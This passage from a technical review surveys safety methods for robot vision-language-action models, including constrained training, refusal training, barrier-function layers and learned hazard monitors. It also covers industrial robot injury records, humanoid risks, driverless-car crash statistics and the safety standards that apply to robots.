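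| Household robot: fetch an object | 14.1; 15% | 8.98; 34% | 5.50; 49% |
| Small wheeled robot: drive to a coloured ball | 22.2; 30% | 14.6; 34% | 6.90; 54% |
| Robot arm: reach past a cylinder | 45.0; 10% | 13.4; 34% | 3.50; 45% |
| Simplified car: avoid obstacles | 45.7; 8% | 2.66; 22% | 1.30; 32% |

SafeVLA reduced violations by 86 per cent when the household robot only had to navigate, but by 36 per cent when it also had to pick something up. Success rates rose too, but part of that increase reflects the drop in violations, because a run with a violation can't count as a success.

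*SafeDojo* (2026), from a team led by researchers at Peking University, reports overall and safe task completion separately for a simulated arm that moves objects around an obstacle. SafeVLA completed 54.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with 52.1 per cent for the model it started from. It completed 45.0 per cent without touching the obstacle, compared with 39.0 per cent. Constrained training therefore made the robot somewhat safer without making it less useful. Both comparisons come from developers of competing methods, who had less reason to tune SafeVLA than their own systems.

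### ShieldVLA: recognising when harm is still avoidable

A cost that appears only when a violation happens may come too late. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20 cm to stop. At 10 cm from the wall, its cost is still zero because it hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the collision.

ShieldVLA learns to recognise such states with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. Let *ℓ*(*s*) be a safety margin that is positive when a state is safe and negative when it violates a constraint. The value of a state is

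*V*(*s*) = max over control policies of [min over time of *γ*ᵗ*ℓ*(*sₜ*)].

The formula finds the smallest margin along each possible continuation, and *V*(*s*) is the largest of these. If *V*(*s*) is negative, every continuation leads to a violation. This is the case for the robot 10 cm from the wall.

A neural network called a critic learns to estimate this value from the robot's experience. Leaving out chance, it updates its estimate for action *a* in state *s* using the next state *s*′:

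*Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *γ*)*ℓ*(*s*) + *γ* min{*ℓ*(*s*), max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)}.

Because the update takes a minimum, a low value in a future state lowers the estimates for earlier states. If the current margin is 10 cm, the best value in the next state is −5 cm and *γ* is 0.99, the new estimate is 0.1 − 4.95 = −4.85 cm. The critic therefore rates the action as unsafe before any violation has occurred.

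The critic also determines what the robot learns from each situation. If it rates the robot's intended action as safe, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training leaves out the task reward and pushes the robot towards actions with a higher safety value. SafeVLA instead weighs reward against cost in every situation.

Tayal and Nambi report that, compared with SafeVLA, ShieldVLA cut cumulative cost by 57 per cent on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The average cut calculated from their figures for individual tasks is somewhat smaller, at 47 per cent if every task counts equally or 55 per cent if the costs are summed before they are compared. The cut in cost ranges from 21 per cent in household navigation to 74 per cent for the arm. Even with ShieldVLA, the household robot failed or violated a constraint in about half of its attempts to fetch an object.

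In a further test on the small wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi kept ShieldVLA's critic but used it to set an ordinary Lagrangian penalty. The cost was 7.8, compared with 14.6 for SafeVLA and 6.9 for the full system, so most of the full system's reduction in cost did not depend on separating the task from safety. The success rate was 33 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the full system, so separating the two goals seems to have mainly helped the robot finish its task.

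### Where ShieldVLA's safety labels come from

The critic needs a safety margin for every camera image, but nobody had measured these margins, so Tayal and Nambi had the open model Qwen3-VL-8B score each image on several questions. For the wheeled robot and the simplified car, the questions were how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is moving towards it or touching it, how clearly it is visible and how much room there is to manoeuvre. For the household robot, the questions covered SafeVLA's five kinds of hazard.

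Software adds up the scores, using weights the researchers chose by hand. It then converts the total into a margin by comparing it with a single label for each run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. Engineers could use this method to turn the exposure modes on a hazard list into training data without labelling every image.

The labels are least accurate just before contact, when they matter most. On 160 selected positions of the wheeled robot, the scores had an AUC of 0.512 in these cases, barely better than chance. A larger model compared images that the scores had ranked wrongly and proposed two extra questions, which raised the AUC to 0.608. The scores would still rank a dangerous image as safer than a safe one about 39 per cent of the time.

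A plain collision signal from the simulator made some robots safer. The wheeled robot's cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8 and the arm's from 3.5 to 1.2, but their success rates also fell, from 54 to 31 per cent and from 45 to 25 per cent respectively. Tayal and Nambi attribute this to the lack of any warning between "safe" and "collision", which made the robots too cautious. The image model's scores are therefore better for balancing safety and usefulness than for minimising harm.

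Homes also look different from training scenes. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting in the wheeled robot's tests, costs rose by about 55 per cent for both SafeVLA and ShieldVLA. In household navigation, SafeVLA's cost rose from 1.82 to 3.27, while ShieldVLA's fell from 1.44 to 0.77. All these tests took place in simulation.

### SafeDojo: practising inside a video model

Reinforcement learning requires the robot to make mistakes, which can cause damage such as a broken glass. *SafeDojo* has the robot practise in a video model that predicts what the robot's camera would show after each group of eight movements. One neural network estimates from the predicted images whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability that the proposed movements will cause contact with an obstacle.

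The second network learned from simulated runs, half of which included collisions. During training, the software compares 16 predicted attempts at the same task. It reinforces those that made more progress than average and discourages those with a higher risk of contact, with the strength of the discouragement set by the current penalty weight.

The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief contact can produce a high cost even in a long run. If a robot touches an obstacle for 16 of 160 steps, the average over the whole run is only 0.1, below the system's limit of 0.2, but the average of the 16 worst steps is 1. The limit still applies to an average over attempts, so many harmless attempts can offset a harmful one. The labels also record only whether contact occurs, so brushing against a cushion counts as much as crushing a hand.

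In simulation, SafeDojo completed 53.3 per cent of tasks without a collision when obstacles stood near the target, as in training, compared with 45.0 per cent for SafeVLA. This advantage did not carry over to new layouts, in which the obstacles stood elsewhere along the arm's path. There, SafeDojo completed 49.6 per cent and SafeVLA 49.5 per cent.

The team also tested a physical arm on five tasks with a box in the way. SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 runs without touching the box, SafeVLA completed 18, and the model both were built from completed 5. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but ten runs per task with one kind of obstacle reveal little about how it would perform in a cluttered kitchen.

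The method was also sensitive to the starting value of the safety penalty weight. On one simulated task, the share of safe successes was 38 per cent with a starting weight of 0.1, 58 per cent with 0.2, and 26 per cent with 0.6. The software adjusts the weight during training, but it made only 20 to 100 updates. At the setting used, exceeding the safety limit by 0.3 raises the weight by only 0.015 per update, so correcting a poor starting weight would have taken many more updates.

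### HazardArena: the same movement in a dangerous setting

A robot that avoids obstacles can still cause harm if the instruction it follows is dangerous. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of scenes that require nearly the same movement, but only one scene in each pair is dangerous. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. In another, it hands a baby a toy or a knife.

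The benchmark has 51 dangerous scenarios in seven categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity. The main tests use ten pairs. Each pair checks the robot's ability, because a robot that fails to insert a fork into a power strip may lack the skill rather than be avoiding the hazard.

Chen and colleagues first trained four vision-language-action models on safe examples only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. At the end of training, one model, π0, completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks and 33 per cent of the dangerous ones.

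Completion rates understate the danger, because a robot can drop an object just before it causes harm. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the robot reached a position from which harm was imminent. When π0 had to insert an object into a power outlet, it succeeded in 44 per cent of runs but reached that position in 80 per cent.

The researchers then added examples of refusal, which software had generated from the dangerous scenarios. In each one, the robot starts the task, approaches the work area and returns to its resting position before the critical point. The researchers used as many refusals as safe examples.

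| Model and training | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed | Critical position reached in dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, safe examples only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0, with refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |
| VLA-Adapter, safe examples only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter, with refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |

Tests of π0 on a physical arm gave similar results. Refusal training reduced the completion rate for dangerous tasks from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent, while the rate for safe tasks hardly changed (46.0 and 47.4 per cent). The team used a soft mannequin in place of a baby and disconnected the power strip.

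Chen and colleagues nevertheless warn that the models may have learned surface patterns instead of what makes an action dangerous. The remaining failures in simulation came mostly from pairs whose safe and dangerous versions looked and sounded alike, such as handing something to a baby. Refusals worked much better for obvious hazards, such as putting something on a hot stove. The average may hide a serious weakness, since 4 per cent over ten tasks could mean 40 per cent on one and none on the others.

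The physical tests do not fully fit this explanation, because completion of the dangerous handover to the baby fell from 82 per cent to zero. But each group of physical tasks had only one dangerous instruction, and the refusal training used the same kind of scenario as the tests, so a robot could do well by learning which instructions to refuse. A stricter experiment would leave one of the seven hazard categories out of the refusal training and then test the robot on that category.

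### VLSA: a constraint layer outside the model

Developers can also leave the control policy unchanged and correct its movements before the robot carries them out. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEGIS, a layer that does this in three steps.

1. A model that processes images and text reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the obstacle most likely to get in the way.
2. An object detector and depth cameras locate the obstacle. Software encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched or flattened sphere) and puts another around the robot's gripper.
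3. At each moment, the software checks whether the proposed movement would bring the two ellipsoids together too fast. If so, it substitutes the closest movement that satisfies the constraint.

The constraint in the third step is a control barrier function. In its simplest form, the distance *D* between the ellipsoids must satisfy

d*D*/d*t* ≥ −*kD*,

where *k* is a constant. If *k* is 2 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 20 cm per second from 10 cm away, but at only 2 cm per second from 1 cm away. At zero distance, it can't move any closer.

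Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if it starts in a safe position and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. The proof assumes that the system has identified and located the obstacle correctly. It also covers only one obstacle and only the gripper, so the robot's elbow could still hit something. In their simulations, AEGIS improved the obstacle avoidance rate by more than 50 per cent and task success by almost 10 per cent.

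*SafeDojo* tested AEGIS with a different vision-language-action model and got much less favourable results. All four systems in the table use the same starting model. The collision figures are averages over 16 tasks, with 50 runs per task.

| System | No collision, training layouts | No collision, new layouts | Task completed safely, training layouts | Task completed safely, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
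| Starting model | 63.9% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| With AEGIS | 81.5% | 88.5% | 28.5% | 30.5% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 75.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 73.8% | 53.3% | 49.6% |

AEGIS avoided the most collisions but completed the fewest tasks. It may have avoided some collisions because the arm got stuck in front of the obstacle. In the training layouts, AEGIS still collided in 18.5 per cent of runs despite the proof, so the proof's assumptions often failed. The contrast with Hu and colleagues' results suggests that a layer that works well with one control policy may work badly with another.

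### WAtcher: looking ahead before each movement

A geometric layer prevents collisions, but many household accidents happen when the robot drops something. The Safe-Guard monitor in *WAtcher* covers both collisions and drops. It works with a control policy that can already generate video of what might happen next.

Before each group of movements, the video part of the control policy predicts the outcome. Safe-Guard, a small separate network, estimates the risk from this prediction, the current images, the robot's position and the proposed movements. If the risk is too high, Safe-Guard rejects the movements, and the robot backs away and plans again. In simulation, the robot stops completely after three rejections in a row. The check adds 32 milliseconds to a decision that takes 92.

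In 400 simulated trials on tasks it had been trained on, Safe-Guard reduced the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0 to 10.8 per cent. For comparison, the researchers tested a geometric layer with access to the exact position of every object. It reduced contacts from 52 to 11 but drops only from 56 to 49, while Safe-Guard reduced drops to 25. A geometric check can miss drops because a gripper that opens slightly too early may not touch anything it shouldn't.

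Backing away often could prevent accidents by itself, so the researchers also tested rejecting movements at random, at the same rate as Safe-Guard. In a smaller set of trials with varied scenes, random rejection reduced the share of hazardous trials only from 27.5 to 25.0 per cent, while Safe-Guard reduced it to 10.0 per cent. Most of Safe-Guard's benefit therefore came from choosing which movements to reject.

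The team then staged three kinds of hazard for a physical arm, with 20 layouts each. Two observers who did not know which system was running counted the hazardous runs from video.

| System on the physical arm | Hazardous runs out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Control policy alone | 43 |
| With a collision check based on depth cameras | 19 |
| With Safe-Guard but no predicted images | 13 |
| With a rival look-ahead monitor | 11 |
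| With Safe-Guard | 6 |

This is strong evidence that a monitor can prevent accidents on a real robot, at least for hazards like those it has learned. Safe-Guard's lead over the other monitor could be due to chance. In 60 further runs without an obstacle, Safe-Guard raised three false alarms. At that rate, a robot doing 50 such jobs a day would back away unnecessarily two or three times. On five ordinary tasks, the arm succeeded in 74.0 per cent of runs with Safe-Guard and 75.5 per cent without it, so the monitor reduced the arm's success rate little, if at all.

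Safe-Guard was less effective on tasks it had not seen in training. In simulation, it cut the share of hazardous trials on four such tasks from 29.8 to 17.3 per cent, a 42 per cent reduction, compared with 60 per cent on familiar tasks. A learned monitor is still limited by its training data, even when it is placed outside the control policy.

### Trained-in safety or a separate layer?

The main argument for training safety into the control policy is that the robot can plan for safety from the start. A layer like AEGIS adjusts one movement at a time, so it can keep an arm away from a glass but may not find a way around it. The comparison in *SafeDojo* supports this, since both trained systems completed more tasks safely than the starting model, while AEGIS completed fewer. Training can also deal with dangerous instructions that a geometric layer can't recognise, such as an instruction to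 hand over a knife, which may require the same movement as handing over a toy.

Hu and colleagues argue for a separate safety layer on the grounds that retraining is expensive and trades safety off against reward. A layer can enforce an explicit limit. Developers can add it without retraining the robot, as they can with a guard model, and test it on its own, which could make it easier to certify.

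The results for new layouts also favour a safety layer. Compared with the starting model, AEGIS increased the share of runs without a collision by about 18 percentage points in both the training layouts and the new ones. SafeDojo's gain fell from about 9 points in the training layouts to 3 in the new ones, and SafeVLA's fell from about 7 to 5. Homes always differ from the training scenes, so these smaller gains show a serious weakness of relying on training alone. But the gain from AEGIS matters less if the arm avoids collisions by getting stuck. The trials of *WAtcher* are better evidence that a layer can prevent accidents while the robot keeps working.

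Chen and colleagues tested both a separate guard model and refusal training on dangerous instructions. The guard model, which assessed the instruction and a camera image, caught every electrical and fire hazard but missed every property hazard. In one case, it let the robot throw away valuables because it did not classify that as harmful. On the physical arm, refusal training reduced completion of that task from 41 per cent to zero. The two approaches therefore miss different hazards, which is a good reason to combine them.

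Combining refusal training with a guard would help more if the two fail in different situations. If refusal training leaves π0 completing 4 per cent of dangerous tasks and the guard misses 23 per cent of hazards, independent failures would leave π0 completing about 0.9 per cent. If the guard missed all the dangerous tasks that π0 still completed after training, the figure would stay at 4 per cent. Safe-Guard is particularly likely to fail alongside the control policy it monitors because it relies on video from that policy. If the video wrongly shows a cup staying in the gripper, the error could mislead both Safe-Guard and the policy.

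To measure this, researchers could start from the same control policy and test a robot with trained-in safety, a separate safety layer, both, and neither. The test should include hazards that neither the training nor the layer has covered, and count harmful events, completed chores and needless stops. Results for each hazard would matter more than the overall average, because a combination that prevents nearly all collisions could still allow the same rare scald as either method alone.

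## Field records and rules: robots in homes, workplaces and public places

Records of robots in use can reveal accidents that no analyst or simulation predicted. But most official records come from factories, and they rarely include how many hours the robots worked.

### Injuries from industrial robots

*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection of robot injury claims so far. The researchers searched the records of Ohio's state insurer and confirmed 1,076 claims by reading the descriptions. In 85 per cent of them, the worker missed no more than seven days of work.

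Many injuries had little to do with the robot's movements. In 19 per cent of claims the robot had no power, and in another third it was unclear from the description whether it did. Overexertion, for example from lifting robot parts, caused 21 per cent of claims. A hazard list that covers only the robot's actions would omit such injuries, as it would if an owner hurt their back carrying a broken robot downstairs.

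Six claims for permanent total disability made up 0.6 per cent of all claims but 49 per cent of the costs. Ranking injuries by frequency alone, without considering severity, would have put these near the bottom.

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths, at least 24 of them during maintenance, often while somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The Machine Record, an online incident registry, describes one such death in 2018 (*Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*). A worker adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell, had the operator restart the robots and watched two full cycles to confirm the repair. During the third cycle the worker stepped in close, and a robot came down on the worker's head. Owners of household robots will do similar things, such as pulling a trapped sleeve out of a gripper,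 without a technician's training.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found that, in severe injury reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), fixed robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet. A humanoid that walks and handles objects could cause both kinds of injury.

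*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* analyses South Korean data on a further 369 accidents that injured operators. The table compares the four records.

| Record | Who reports | What it counts | What is missing | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio claims (Suresh and colleagues) | Workers, through the state insurer | 1,076 claims, 2001–2020 | Most very large employers, the self-employed, injuries without a claim | Unknown |
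| US deaths (Layne) | Government agencies, using death certificates, investigations and news | 41 deaths, 1992–2017 | Deaths whose descriptions lack the search terms | Unknown |
| US severe injuries (Sanders and colleagues) | Employers | 77 accidents, 2015–2022 | Minor injuries and near misses | Unknown |
| South Korea (*Critical Hazard Factors*) | National accident statistics | 369 accidents, 2009–2019 | Injuries to people other than operators | Only each sector's share of robots |

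Without exposure data, it is hard to tell whether robots have become safer. Ohio's claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards may have contributed. But they had no reliable employee counts, so fewer factory workers or more self-insured employers could also explain part of the fall. US deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. That suggests fewer deaths per robot, if US installations followed the worldwide trend.

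In the Korean study, manufacturing had 96 per cent of the accidents and 89 per cent of the industrial robots, so it had about three times as many accidents per robot as other sectors. This crude comparison does not account for operating hours. Factory robots may run much longer each day than robots elsewhere, so they could still be safer per hour.

These figures contain almost nothing about homes or hospitals. Only 12 of the Ohio claims came from healthcare and social assistance, and only 64 involved mobile robots. When a household robot hurts somebody, there is usually no employer to report it. The hospital injury reports that Sermanet and colleagues used for ASIMOV could include some of these accidents, but only if the victim goes to hospital and the staff record that a robot was involved.

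### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are already in public places, but no one has published comparable statistics on them. HumanoidMegaHub, a site that tracks the industry, cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

Shipments are a poor substitute for hours of use. If each of these robots worked one hour a week for six months, the total would be about 1 million hours, and ten injuries would mean one per 100,000 hours. At 40 hours a week, the total would be about 40 million hours, and ten injuries would mean one per 4 million.

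Much of the public evidence consists of videos. In Landymore (2026), *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, a Chinese robot training for a competition hits a wall, falls on its back and throws sparks. An analyst can use such a video to add two scenarios to a hazard list, a fall and damage to electrical parts, but not to estimate how often they happen. People share spectacular failures but rarely film less dramatic hazards, such as a robot leaving a pan handle sticking out over the hob.

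Falls are a particular concern because humanoids are heavy. Levi (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report in Hebrew, lists weight, falls and the lack of clear standards among experts' worries. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an opinion article in a trade magazine, points out that a wheeled warehouse robot stops when it loses power, while a two-legged robot of up to 150 pounds (68 kg) falls wherever it happens to be. If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid rod, its head reaches the floor at

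√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second,

or about 25 km/h. An emergency stop that cuts the power could therefore injure the person it should protect.

In September, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid for work close to people (Claims Journal, 2026, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*). The robot drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Kneeling presumably lets it lose power without toppling. That seems sensible in a warehouse, but a home robot would need a separate test of the same movement on a staircase or while holding a pot of soup.

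### Driverless cars: a record with known exposure

Records for driverless cars are much better, because companies and regulators count miles as well as crashes. Waymo estimates that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company equates this with 841 fewer injury crashes (Slashdot (2026), in *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

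An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for humans (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). That is about 64 crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 203. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction is probably between 60 and 76 per cent. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. An average can hide a local problem, and the same could happen with robots in different homes.

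Some of the reduction in injuries may not come from better driving. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state regulator data to show that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, but drove nearly half of its miles without a passenger. An empty car can injure only people outside it, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver who could be hurt. This matters less for the independent study, which compares crashes instead of injury crashes.

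On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua reports that several of the cars had entered a construction closure and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car crashed. It paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

This is consistent with the 82 per cent figure. The incidents add nothing to the count of injury crashes, and even a serious weakness in rare situations can have little effect on an average over 270 million miles. But road workers inside a closure depend on drivers staying out of it, so the number of closures entered per 1,000 encountered would be more informative for them than crashes per million miles.

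### How an incident should return to the scenario list

After an event like this, engineers first need to know where their process failed. If the scenario was missing from the list, they can add it. Adding an entry won't fix the problem if the scenario was already listed but simulated unrealistically, or if the car was trained on realistic examples and still failed.

If the scenario was missing, the engineers can work through the pipeline again. The table is an illustration and doesn't describe Waymo's own procedure.

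| Step | What the freeway incident could add |
|---|---|
| 1. Assets | Road workers, and the police officers protecting them |
| 2. Exposure modes | A person on foot in a closed lane could be in the path of a moving car |
| 3. Scenarios | The car treats a police car blocking the road as an ordinary obstacle and drives around it |
| 4. Simulated data | Closures with different cones, signs, lighting and traffic, with and without police |
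| 5. Training | Models that recognise a closure, and a rule to stop before it and ask a person for help |

Before retraining, the engineers should run the old software in the new simulation. If the simulated car stays out of the closure, the simulation lacks whatever misled the real car, and training on it may achieve little. They should also reserve the recorded incident and closures from other sites for the final test.

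The simulated data also need scenes where driving around a police car is correct, such as when an officer parked at the roadside is waving traffic past. Otherwise the car could learn to stop behind every police vehicle, which is dangerous on a freeway.

In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit thinks robots need to learn from every failure, and that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems for doing so. A data company has an interest in selling such systems, but the point is sound, because a manufacturer without a way to record near misses would have to wait for injuries to learn what is unsafe.

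### Adapting the rules to a home

Lessons from one home may not apply in another, whereas a car maker can reuse what it learns about road closures on many roads. Dorofeev and colleagues therefore start with general rules, such as a force limit based on a typical ceramic cup, and add a register of the objects in the home. The register combines general databases with the owner's instructions, such as keeping things away from the edge of the glass table.

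Take a vase that weighs 1 kg. To lift it, a gripper with two fingers has to press on each side with a force of at least

*F* = *mg*/(2*μ*),

where *m* is the mass of the vase and *μ* is the friction between finger and vase. If *μ* is 0.4 when the vase is dry, each finger needs about 12 newtons. If water halves the friction, each needs about 25. Suppose the porcelain can safely take 20 newtons. The general rule "handle fragile objects carefully" then becomes two local ones: never press harder than 20 newtons, and don't lift this vase when it is wet.

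The table also needs its own rule. If the owner polishes it and halves the friction, a can slides twice as far after the same bump. The old margin may then be too small, even though nobody has moved or bought anything.

As a child develops, a rule that once suited the child could become dangerous within months, even if the owner changes nothing. A baby who learns to crawl can reach a cable on the floor, and a few months later the same child can stand up and pull down a tablecloth.

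Dorofeev and colleagues propose repeating their hazard search whenever the owner buys furniture or the robot gains new abilities. Other changes should trigger a new search too.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new or newly polished table | Edge margin, detection of the edge | Placement tests on that table |
| A child starts to climb | Heights and distances that counted as out of reach | Scenarios with hot, sharp or heavy objects |
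| A guest brings a dog | The assumption that nothing fast moves at floor level | Navigation and carrying tasks |
| A new gripper | Force limits and braking distances | All lifting and handover tests |
| A retrained control policy | Any test result that depended on the old behaviour | The full set of tests, including ordinary chores |

The robot or its owner also has to notice the change. The robot may recognise a new table, but it probably can't see that polish has made the old one slippery. The owner may mention the dog but is unlikely to report a change in friction. For such cases, the robot needs either margins wide enough to cover plausible changes or a cautious way to measure the changes, such as nudging an empty plastic cup.

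### Who does the work, and who sees the data

EHS Today explains that under Part 2 of R15.08, the US standard for industrial mobile robots, an organisation that uses robots in a warehouse must carry out a site-specific risk assessment before installing them. As an example of what the assessment should catch, the article describes a 2018 accident in which a robot in a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot was working as designed, but nobody had planned for what it was carrying.

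A hospital could do this work in a similar way because it already has staff responsible for safety, but a family has no such staff. A technician could visit each home, but at two hours each, visits for 38,000 robots would take 76,000 hours, or about 42 years of full-time work. The technician would also have to return after many of the changes in the table.

Dorofeev and colleagues suggest giving people a simple interface where they play the attacker and try to cause an accident. Owners could be good at this because they know their households, for example that a toddler throws spoons or a cat sleeps on the stove. But an owner's failure to think of an accident is weak evidence of safety, and owners are likely to stop playing long before they have found all the hazards.

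The manufacturer could reasonably maintain the general scenarios and run the simulations, while the robot looks for changes and the owner answers short questions about things only the owner knows. The manufacturer should remain responsible for choosing safe limits when the owner doesn't answer. Otherwise the most dangerous homes may get the least protection, because parents of small children have the least time to answer questions.

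The digital twin also creates a privacy problem because it can reveal valuables, medicines, the children's bedrooms and when the house is empty. Visitors and care workers may also appear in the recordings without having agreed to be recorded. Yet the manufacturer needs reports from many homes, because records from one household are weak evidence about other households.

A home robot could keep its map and images in the home and send only a short description of each near miss, such as "child, table edge, full cup, 12 cm". That would be enough to add a known kind of scenario to everyone's list. It could be inadequate for a new kind of accident, because the software that writes the description may leave out the unfamiliar detail that caused it. For serious incidents, the manufacturer could ask the household for permission to examine the full recording.

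### When an update voids earlier tests

A small software change can undo a safety measure. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* describes a 2019 accident with an automated guided vehicle. Somebody had changed the vehicle's software so that it treated an area it used to avoid as free. The vehicle then set down a pallet of tiles there and pinned an employee who was labelling other pallets. A colleague pressed the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but the stop failed.

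Earlier tests of the vehicle's route and brakes could all have been accurate, but they no longer applied because they depended on the vehicle staying out of the area.

An update therefore invalidates a test result when it changes something the result depended on. New wording on the robot's screen doesn't affect braking tests. A new map can invalidate tests of where the robot may go, but not tests of its gripper force. After engineers retrain the control policy, they can't tell from the change in the network which behaviours are affected. They should therefore repeat every behavioural test unless they can show that a separate safety layer enforces the limit being tested and that the update leaves this layer unchanged.

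Field evidence takes longer to collect than simulated test results. By the rule of three, showing that a robot fails in less than one in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure. A fleet of 500 robots that each do 50 tasks a day could reach that number in little more than a day, but one robot in one home would take 600 days. If updates arrive every month, the fleet can establish a new average failure rate after each one, but a robot in a single home never completes enough tasks between updates to establish its own rate.

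The households would also bear the risk during this period. A manufacturer could reduce it by first running the new software without letting it control the robot, and comparing its proposed movements with those of the old version. It could then release the update to a few homes before the rest. Both methods are better at catching common failures than rare ones.

Waymo's record is similarly limited. Its 270 million miles were driven over a long period in which the software changed, and probably far more of them were on city streets than on freeways. The record is good evidence about the service as a whole but weaker evidence about how the latest version handles a closed freeway.

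### What the rules require

Current rules fit factories better than homes. The table lists the main ones for robots.

| Rule | Edition or date | Covers | Hazard analysis and learned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | 2025 | Industrial robots and their integration into a workplace | Risk assessment of the robot and its application |
| ISO 13482 | 2014; ISO has since drafted a revision covering service robots more broadly | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Risk assessment, with a list of typical hazards |
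| ISO 25785-1 | In development since 2025 | Industrial robots that have to balance actively, such as humanoids | Not yet settled |
| R15.08, Part 2 | 2023 | Industrial mobile robots at a particular site (US) | Site-specific risk assessment |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Adopted in 2023, with application from 20 January 2027 | Machinery sold in the EU | Risk assessment, and outside assessment of some learned safety functions |

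In October 2026, Koetsier described standards for humanoids outside safety cages as nowhere near ready. Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, also found that standards lagged behind the technology. Even a finished ISO 25785-1 would not cover homes, because its scope is industrial.

The EU regulation deals with machine learning most directly. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise as a machine's behaviour evolves in ways they intended. If a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must involve an independent body in certifying it. People could dispute whether this wording covers models that learn before sale and stay fixed afterwards.

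The regulation also requires that a self-evolving machine stay within its defined task and movement space. This is straightforward for a robot that stacks boxes in a marked area. The manufacturer of a household robot could define the task as "household chores" and the space as "the home", but this would restrict very little. A narrower definition, such as "carry objects under 2 kg without blades or hot liquids", would be easier to test but less attractive to buyers.

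Under the regulation, a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and so makes new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes the change can then take on the manufacturer's duties. The regulation also requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, which could help investigators establish which version was running when an accident happened.

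Existing rules may also define safety too narrowly for robots at home. Odinokov and Yavorskiy cite a review by Martinetti and colleagues, who criticised rules based on the older Machinery Directive for addressing only physical risks. Martinetti and colleagues proposed that the definition of safety also cover psychological effects, cybersecurity and harms that appear long after the interaction. A robot that frightens a person with dementia could then be considered unsafe even if it injures nobody.

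### Can hazard lists and synthetic data support certification?

Odinokov and Yavorskiy propose using the synthetic datasets as "formal test oracles", meaning that a certifier would treat the labels as the right answers. Together with an audit of the hazard list, this would give regulators more to examine than a finished neural network and an assurance that it works.

An inspector can see from a hazard list that the manufacturer considered children, stairs and hot liquids but left out pets. The labels are more problematic if they record only whether the robot kept to the 10 cm rule, as in the kindergarten example. The certificate would then show that the model follows the manufacturer's rule, but not that the rule protects anyone.

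Synthetic data would be stronger evidence if an independent laboratory made the test scenes, kept them secret, labelled them by outcome, and then recreated a sample with a real robot and props. The failure rate in the laboratory's scenes may still differ greatly from the rate in homes.

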